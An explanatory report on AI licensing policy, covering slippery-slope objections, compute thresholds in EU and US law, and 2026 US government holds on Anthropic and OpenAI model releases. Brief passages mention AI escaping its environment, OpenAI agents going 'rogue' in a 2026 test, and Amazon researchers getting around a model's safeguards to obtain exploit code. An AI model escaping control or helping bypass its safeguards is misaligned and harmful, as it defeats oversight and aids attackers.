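A form of less than two pages would have provided a fast track for self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and similar systems. This exemption depended mainly on what a system was for, and Mowshowitz would have preferred one based on what it could do. He also noted that the agency would have had to check every year whether its thresholds were strict enough, but not whether they were still necessary, so nothing required it to loosen a threshold that had become pointless. The rules for truck drivers are slightly better in this respect, because their regulator may halve the random testing rate after two years of good results.

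By April 2025 the bill covered only developers who spent at least $1 billion on training, and it exempted narrow AI systems. Independent auditors would first certify the safeguards, and a new federal office could demand more before granting a permit, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). The group, which has since closed, narrowed its proposals over two years, partly in response to criticism. This is the opposite of what the slippery-slope objection predicts. But no agency administered the proposals, and most of the routes Volokh describes begin only after a first step has become law.

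### Three licences and a list of bans

The campaign group ControlAI proposed a broader scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. National AI safety institutes would become regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence if they can perform more than 10^17 calculations a second, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically if the application adds no significant capability.

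The threshold for data centres is much lower than the threshold for models. A data centre running constantly at 10^17 calculations a second would need about three years to perform 10^25 of them. One reason for the gap is that a developer could split the work among several sites, but the lower threshold means the licence would cover many companies that will never train a frontier model.

The scheme also includes bans that apply below the thresholds. The regulator could delete a system or prosecute its developer if the system surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, escaped its designated environment, or improved other AI systems. The ban on improving other AI systems could reach very far, because OpenAI reported in June 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI development. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI's scheme would therefore license much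 of the supply chain from the start, so critics can object to its breadth without predicting that licensing will spread.

### Falling costs and wider enforcement

The argument closest to a true slippery slope is about enforcement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so the government has to look for them, probably by monitoring data centres. But better chips and algorithms keep making it cheaper to train a model of any given ability. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

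At that price, far more organisations could train such a model. The government would then have to accept that its licence no longer controlled models of that ability, or adopt what Narayanan and Kapoor called "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". Volokh described the same process, in which evasion leads to stricter enforcement. It also led the Transportation Department to have observers watch some workers urinate during drug tests. On this argument, licensing would widen even if nobody wanted to license small developers for their own sake.

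Supporters of a high threshold can reply that they would stop controlling a level of ability once anyone could download a model that had it, as in Larsen's approach. On this view, licensing delays public access to an ability, and the number of licensed developers stays small because the threshold rises as the best models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in 2023 that licensing might provide a delay of a few years. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

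Giving up a licensing requirement is easiest when defenders can use the delay it creates, for example to repair software before attackers get a model that finds the flaws. It is much harder if the licensed ability is designing a pathogen, which remains dangerous even when it requires less computing power. A government that licensed models for this reason would have a good safety argument for extending the requirement to smaller and smaller data centres. The expansion would pass the test of whether the original danger explains the wider scope, but people could still reasonably fear it because enforcement would become far more intrusive.

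In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "slippery slope" and ask supporters of strong controls where they would draw the line: would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries? Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if supporters can't answer, we should expect demands for government power to keep growing as AI improves, and to grow again with the next powerful technology. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products but had not said how.

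The challenge is fair to Thompson, but the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI had largely answered the first two questions. The 2024 bill would have required a permit for each high-concern model and effectively ruled out publishing its weights. Because the bill included these restrictions from the start, they are not evidence that a modest licence would lead to them, even if they seem excessive.

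The essay's historical examples are also mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator's first draft of a bill would have criminalised sharing any bomb-making information online, but the final law applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, then retreated after court rulings and a change of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor use these cases to argue against restrictions, but the restrictions became narrower in both. In their example of expansion, the FBI's surveillance grew after terrorists began using dynamite.

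Regulators may also have their own reasons to ask for more testing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* quotes Henry Miller and David Henderson, two critics of US drug regulation, who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover". Officials will probably be blamed more for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one. This incentive would make testing slower and heavier for models that already need a licence, but would only indirectly extend licensing to more models.

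### Who gets the full model

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reviewed Anderljung and colleagues' paper and argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee that a computer will never be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chatbot, rather than the model itself. Employees of the licensed companies would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones, while everyone else would fall further behind or try to steal it. A board that decided who could train these models might become the most powerful group in the world.

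Most of this is an objection to licensing itself. If Howard is right, a licence that covered three companies and never spread would still do the damage. But he also predicted a spread, because people can train a model by connecting many personal computers over the internet, so full enforcement would eventually reach gamers' graphics cards. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, a contributor to the licensing paper, who had written elsewhere that exhaustive enforcement through computer chips would mean policing people's own machines, and that this would be "highly unacceptable". Shavit meant this as a limit, but Howard thought a government serious about control would have to cross it. Mowshowitz expected training on scattered machines to remain too inefficient for the most dangerous models for some time, which would postpone the problem.

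Howard's argument is weakest where it relies on a guarantee of safety. A driving licence doesn't guarantee that a driver will never kill anyone, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release, depending on the assessed risk. Howard also listed causes of concentration other than licensing, including the cost of training and Google's huge stores of data, so licensing should be blamed only for the concentration it adds.

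Howard preferred to regulate risky uses. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Anderljung and colleagues had a good reply: developers use models internally and let outsiders test them well before release. OpenAI's agents went rogue during a test in July 2026, and a law that covered only commercial products would have applied too late. Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent, which now looks far too low.

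### Incumbents and everyone else

Altman's proposal led many people to suspect that large AI companies wanted licensing in order to keep out competitors. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established firms, and suggested subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before regulators could work for the companies they had supervised. The 2024 bill would have barred people from serving as senior officials if they owned AI shares or had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years.

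Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, from 2013 to 2017. Broadcasters originally received their licences on the understanding that they would serve the public with fair and diverse programmes. Over time, he wrote, the industry got many of these duties weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them from competition.

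Capture can therefore make a licence weaker for those who hold it. It can also extend the licence to more people, as when North Carolina's dentists tried to stop beauty salons from whitening teeth. A licensed AI company would gain similarly if developers of free models needed a licence too, and it would have the money and expertise to lobby for that. Licensing could credibly spread this way for reasons unrelated to danger. The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. It called prior approval disastrous in 2025, which a company that simply wanted a barrier against competitors would have had little reason to do. Even a firm that could easily get a licence may dislike waiting for one.

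Narayanan and Kapoor also worried about concentration. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single security flaw affects all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rejects once may be rejected everywhere. Licensing would cause these harms, too, even if it never spread.

Wheeler also thought Altman's licence was too narrow because it would cover a handful of large companies and leave out everyone who used smaller open models, which are good enough for fraud or faked video. He compared these users to pirate radio stations, one of which his agency had traced to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He thought Altman had "two-thirds of the right idea", a specialist agency and safety standards, but that the standards should apply to every AI provider.

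Wheeler wanted to extend the standards without extending the licence, so his proposal differs from the demand for equal treatment that Volokh describes, though it might look like one. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet the communications regulator's technical criteria, although nobody needed a broadcaster's licence to make it. Rules of this kind may reduce the pressure for wider licensing, because officials can act against a harmful use of a small model without requiring permission to build it. Registration seems to have reduced that pressure for some occupations.

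Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) instead proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, so that the law would not depend on particular models or uses. A student who adapts a powerful open model would fall outside the law however well the model performed. The bill's $1 billion spending threshold works similarly. It protects small developers better than a benchmark score does, but if training gets cheaper, it will miss dangerous models that cost less to train.

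### Permission to publish software

When the 2024 bill appeared, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring government permission to speak or publish, and US courts are especially suspicious of it. If a model's code and weights count as speech, a licence is objectionable from the first model it covers. Mowshowitz complained that critics like Duffield say this about almost every bill, which makes it hard to tell when they are right. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) favours restricting dangerous models but takes the legal risk more seriously, arguing that approval rules need careful design to survive challenges under the First Amendment and administrative law.

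A related fear is that officials would use the licence for purposes other than safety. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the government would probably use an approval system for AI to punish companies it dislikes, and that the danger is greater because AI produces expressive content. The 2024 bill gave some grounds for this fear, since officials were to consider an applicant's reputation as well as its safety plans. Mowshowitz, who supported much of the bill, could imagine an administration using the reputation clause to deny Elon Musk a permit.

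The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as an actual case. It says that China's register of algorithms began as a light requirement that applied after a product's release, but became licensing when officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". If this account is right, it is a clear example of the slippery slope, because political loyalty has nothing to do with danger to third parties. But the Chinese government already controlled what people could publish, so it would probably have censored chatbots without a register. The case is therefore better evidence of how a government can misuse licensing than of licensing leading to censorship. In the United States, the left-leaning Center for American Progress wrote of the government's actions in 2026 that "[n]o single step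 creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one".

### The cost of having no licence

Supporters of licensing think a dangerous model could do far more harm than an unnecessary rule. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said it was unreasonable to bet the world's future on every developer always being "perfectly responsible". A legislature can also repeal a law, whereas a developer can't recall weights that people have copied. Howard replied that bad regulation can take decades to undo if some people profit from it. American occupational licences are evidence for his point, since they almost never disappear. Encryption controls show that a government can loosen restrictions, but those controls had powerful commercial opponents, while an AI licence might have powerful beneficiaries.

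Companies that act cautiously without a common rule also put themselves at a competitive disadvantage. Anews reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and later cited this disadvantage as a reason for shared standards.

Without a licence, governments might improvise harsher controls in an emergency. An earlier licence that prevented a disaster might therefore make sweeping controls less likely, contrary to the slippery-slope objection. Mowshowitz defended the 2024 bill's emergency powers partly by arguing that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would try to stop it whether or not Congress had passed a law. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect governments that neglect ordinary precautions to end up taking more extreme measures, though the precautions they have in mind are better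 cyber-defence, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and help for hospitals and schools.

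## How legal thresholds for AI models move over time

Governments have so far adopted much milder rules than these licensing proposals. Several laws use compute thresholds to identify the most capable models, but none makes a developer wait for permission to train or release one. Most only require developers to publish or report information. The thresholds still matter to the slippery-slope objection, because the number of models above a fixed threshold can multiply even if no legislator, judge or official decides to widen the law.

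### The main thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | In force | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the government |
| California's SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training costs | Vetoed September 2024 | Write a safety plan, take reasonable care |
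| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force | Publish safety information, report incidents |

The European Union's rules are the most demanding of those in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose, and so which developers have basic transparency and copyright duties. The Stack reported in July 2025 that at least 201 models were above it.

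New York and Illinois have since passed laws related to California's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described earlier bills in those two states that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits.

The American rule that came closest to a licence concerned exports. In October 2023 President Biden set 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for reporting. In January 2025 his administration used the same number to define the "controlled models" in its export rules, which restricted sending a model's weights abroad. Officials thus reused the threshold for a mild duty in a stricter one fifteen months later, much as Volokh would expect. But both rules were about national security, so the danger that prompted the first may well explain the second. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind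 the export rules.

### A $20 million training run

Suppose that a training run just large enough to cross a legal threshold costs $20 million. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same run costs

$20 million × (1/2)^(5/2) ≈ $3.5 million

after five years. A company with $4 million to spend could not have crossed the threshold at the start, but now it can, although nobody has changed a word of the law.

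The starting price is roughly right for the EU threshold. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive said the run cost "a few $10M's". The assumed rate is also close to current estimates. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, which would bring the cost down to $3.7 million.

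Better algorithms change the result much more. Gundlach and his co-authors use an estimate that algorithmic progress makes each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective every year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of 3.92 a year, or about 926 over five years. Matching the model that cost $20 million would then cost about $22,000.

Cheaper hardware brings more companies above the threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same ability below it. If algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^25 FLOP after a little over two years. A fixed threshold could therefore cover many more companies and still miss models with the ability that led legislators to set it. The 2.8 figure is an average for language models, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous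 skill may fall faster or more slowly.

### How many models are above each line

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This is faster than hardware prices have fallen, because companies also spend more. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly twice the computation of the EU threshold. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 50 times the threshold. A model can now be far behind the leaders and still count as posing systemic risk.

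| Line | Models above it in mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | – |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 |
| One-tenth of the largest run so far | – | 14 to 16 new models a year |

Kumar and Manning (2025) made the forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total computation available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their middle estimates are 165 models above the EU threshold and 81 above the American one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

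These figures don't count the models that a law covers. The forecasts include models that no company will offer in Europe, which makes them too high for the EU, but they leave out many obscure models and modified versions. Many developers don't disclose how much computation they use, so Epoch AI often infers it from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also found another 22 models that might be above 10^25 FLOP. Growth isn't guaranteed either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's pretraining, the main first stage of training, than for its predecessor's.

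Whether the extra coverage is a slippery slope depends on why the legislature chose the threshold. If it chose 10^25 FLOP because models above that level have dangerous capabilities, the same reason applies to the hundredth such model as to the first. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a different reason for the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. When officials chose it, the most capable models had used half that or less, so a model above the threshold would have had unknown capabilities. On that reasoning, the law should stop covering models once people understand them, which a fixed threshold cannot do. By 2028, most models above the threshold may be quite ordinary.

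### Dangerous models below the line

A fixed threshold can also miss models that lawmakers would have wanted to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and perform better when given more time. The small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models were probably below even the EU threshold.

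*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that no legal threshold counts the computation a model spends on extra thinking when people use it. In Ansari's example, a developer who would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts at each question. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

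Regulators also have to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart. They also ask what happens if a model keeps learning from its users after release. Regulators who counted all of this computation would bring more models under the law without changing the threshold. Companies have an incentive to argue for the narrowest definition, and two states with the same threshold might cover different models.

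### Measured ability and relative position

Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on what a model can do. A test of whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen is much closer to the feared harm than a count of calculations, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, so lawmakers cannot use it to decide who needs to take precautions during training. Developers can, by contrast, estimate computation in advance. Experts also disagree about which tests to trust, whereas two engineers with the same records should roughly agree on how much computation a training run used.

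Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo's (2025) comments on the group's draft, also favours combining compute with tests of ability. Requiring a model to exceed both thresholds could limit a law's scope quite well, since a large but harmless model would drop out after testing. However, the law would still miss a small, dangerous model. Covering models above either threshold would catch that one but would also extend the law to many more models.

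A relative definition of frontier AI covers whichever models are among the most advanced at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

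Definitions set relative to the leading models are good at preventing the drift that fixed numbers allow. Kumar and Manning forecast a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run between 2025 and 2028, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. But a model can leave the category because a competitor built a better one, even if it is just as dangerous as before. A developer may also find it hard to predict whether its next model will qualify. Brundage and colleagues warn that very few systems may be in scope if progress slows. They also warn that a definition based on general ability will miss a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, that does badly on ordinary tests but is dangerous in its own field.

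A legal threshold could also depend on how familiar regulators are with a model. American law requires chemical makers to get clearance for any "new" substance, meaning one not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Once a substance is added to the list, it no longer counts as new. *Legal Considerations* suggests that models could similarly leave the frontier category when regulators become familiar with them. This is a real limiting principle, because the justification for regulating a model ends once it is familiar. However, it covers only unfamiliar risks, so a model that regulators know to be dangerous would need a separate rule.

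### Large developers instead of large models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers, perhaps those whose annual spending on AI research or computation exceeds a threshold. They expect the rule to cover five to ten American firms. It would have covered OpenAI's small reasoning models as well as its large ones. It would also let regulators examine activities that aren't tied to a single model, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against employees who might sabotage its safety systems.

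Supporters of regulating whole AI companies see it partly as a way to learn. Nobody yet knows which properties make a model dangerous or how to write them into a statute, and a regulator that oversees the whole company is more likely to notice them early. Financial regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, because risky financial products change too quickly for a law to list.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds for developers. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by some conventional measures, such as number of employees, while a big retailer that is only experimenting with AI counts as large. This is a good objection to thresholds based on employee numbers, but it is weak against those based on AI spending. Their other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, is harder to answer because it showed that a fairly small organisation can build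 an influential and potentially risky model. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute thresholds for now.

A fixed spending threshold can also cover more firms over time. Epoch AI found that investment in the largest training run has been growing about threefold a year. If other developers' budgets grow at a similar rate, a threshold that covers ten firms today could cover many more within a few years. The added companies could at least afford lawyers, and developers would remain exempt while they stayed small. SB 53's revenue test gives small developers some of the same protection, but the law's duties still depend on the size of a model.

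SB 1047 set a $100 million minimum, so the amount of computation needed to bring a model under the law would have risen automatically as computation became cheaper. If the computation a dollar buys grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, that amount would have risen about fivefold in five years. This would have exempted companies that trained outdated models cheaply, though at recent growth rates the largest training runs grow about fivefold in a single year.

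### Companies that modify models

Many more companies adapt models than train them from scratch, so a law's rules for companies that modify models could affect its scope more than its threshold does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that adapted it would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to take on a provider's duties. That is more than the threshold for a completely new model and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

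SB 1047 instead set a fixed compute threshold for developers who modify existing models. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. The minimum cost would have protected small firms even as compute prices fell.

Both rules measure effort, which is a poor guide to danger here. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation and would fall outside either rule. But covering every modification would bring thousands of hobbyists and small companies under laws written for a handful of developers. Arnold and Bernardo suggest dividing the duties. Similar models could share one set of paperwork, while rules against a specific danger might have to also apply to modified versions of a model. Wider rules would then cover more companies without imposing every duty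 on each one.

### Who can change a threshold

In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changes. The Commission can do this without a new law, through a measure called a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the model's size, abilities and number of users.

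The power to designate models is broad. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the numerical threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's wording suggests, because officials with limited staff need a simple way to decide where to look. But designation could still bring smaller models under the law one at a time, so critics worried about expansion have more reason to watch that power than the threshold.

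The American order similarly required the Commerce Department to define the covered models and update the definition regularly. This arrangement was even easier to undo, and President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum. SB 53 leaves its definitions to the legislature, and a state department recommends changes each year.

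If Congress gave a federal agency power over a threshold, courts and procedural rules would limit how the agency used it. The agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule usually adds several more months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted sales of AI chips to China.

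Agencies can also no longer rely on *Chevron*, the doctrine under which the Federal Aviation Administration won its case over repair subcontractors. *Legal Considerations* gives another example, in which the Energy Department decided in 2010 that a law on "small electric motors" covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, but the department won in court the next year. A rule like that would be less likely to survive today.

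The paper also describes a hypothetical federal licence for frontier models. The agency at first uses a compute threshold. Ten years later, developers learn to build very capable systems with little computation, and the agency adds a capability test to cover them. A court might strike this down under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. American law therefore has a working defence against an agency that gradually expands a licence. But the court would be blocking an extension that the original danger might fully justify. The comment procedure also slows an agency that wants to exempt harmless models.

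### Fear of overreach

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names, think legislators leave out ways to update a threshold partly for fear that an agency will overreach. It might apply a law about extreme risks to mundane chatbots, or multiply the number of covered models by a hundred or more. Arnold and Bernardo propose letting the agency make changes but limiting in advance which changes it can make.

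The main proposed tool is a clause that states the law's purpose and requires later updates to follow it. One version would allow an agency to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. Another would require the agency to exclude models it is confident pose little danger. The law should also specify the evidence officials must consider, set regular review dates, assign the reviews to a body with enough expertise and staff, and allow public comment.

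The first version of the clause uses "or", so an agency could cover the world's best weather model, which is the most advanced in its domain but poses no threat. Replacing "or" with "and" would prevent this, but it would also exempt a dangerous model that had fallen slightly behind the best. The second version depends on officials being confident, and officials who expect to be blamed for a mistake may rarely be confident.

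Arnold and Bernardo also propose ways to narrow a law without moving its main threshold. Legislators can exempt small businesses or give them lighter duties, and can exempt a model that has been in use for months without contributing to the feared harm. Arnold and Bernardo would generally exempt open models but allow restrictions later if officials could show that these models materially increased a specific risk, that milder measures were not enough, and that the restriction was narrow. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expand the law, as Scalia wanted for drug testing. Exempting models with a good record would go further than the transport rules, which only reduce the rate of testing.

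A law's scope still changes if legislators refuse to let an agency update the threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply that the number of models above the EU threshold would grow about fivefold between 2025 and 2028 if the threshold stayed the same. An agency that raised it regularly would keep the law closer to its original scope than one with no power to act. Arnold and Bernardo complain that SB 1047 allowed no updates except for inflation. This is true of the cost minimum, but they seem to overlook the state agency's power over the compute threshold.

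### Changes so far

Formal changes have mostly narrowed these rules. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test would have kept covering models with dangerous abilities as those abilities came to require less compute. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a $100 million minimum training cost, so the final bill covered only models that met both the compute and cost thresholds. The governor vetoed it anyway. SB 53 then combined the compute threshold with a revenue test and relied mainly on disclosure.

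An older compute threshold moved in the same direction. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by how many operations they could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became useless, and the controls did little for several years.

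In Europe, the pressure has also been to cover fewer models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although tens of additional models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026).

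The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. Another firm, Steptoe, lists among the most important changes a delay to the duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Those duties depend on a system's purpose, not on how much computation went into it. In September 2026, Ansari still gave the Act's computation threshold as 10^25 FLOP. Only a handful of models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, had passed that threshold when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. By mid-2025, at least 33 had.

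## US government control of AI model releases in 2026

No American law requires AI developers to get government permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models until the Commerce Department let it release them again, and OpenAI limited a launch to customers the government had approved. Critics call this de facto licensing. The administration denies that developers need its approval.

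### The order of 2 June

The government's concern began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic shared with a limited group of companies and institutions in April, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws in software to distribute more widely. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI soon had to take down its announcement of new testing agreements because the White House was still working on its own policy, a person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government*.

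Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had compared the planned policy to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly opposed an early draft, while OpenAI supported the order. The final version shortened the government's review period to 30 days, according to The Washington Times (2026), so the policy's scope narrowed before it began.

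Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other partners received it, and help officials choose those partners.

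Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that officials can't use the section to create a licence, although news reports described it as a ban on licensing. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already had, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

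### The controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

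The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the method gave attackers only what they could get from other models.

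On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and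 staff and computing power for joint research.

It isn't clear whether the new classifier or the promises persuaded the department. Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That is a much vaguer condition than fixing a known weakness, since a government could say that almost any demand on a company serves the country's interests.

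### Twenty approved customers

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, whereas Anthropic's own programme had given about 200 firms access to Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not government approval of each customer.

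OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limits a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but in a post quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

The limits covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheaper ones. OpenAI described the middle version, Terra, as roughly level with its earlier model GPT-5.5, which makes the limits on Terra harder to explain than those on Sol, the strongest version. However, OpenAI reported that all three improved markedly at hacking tasks when given more time to reason, so officials may have had grounds for concern about Terra too.

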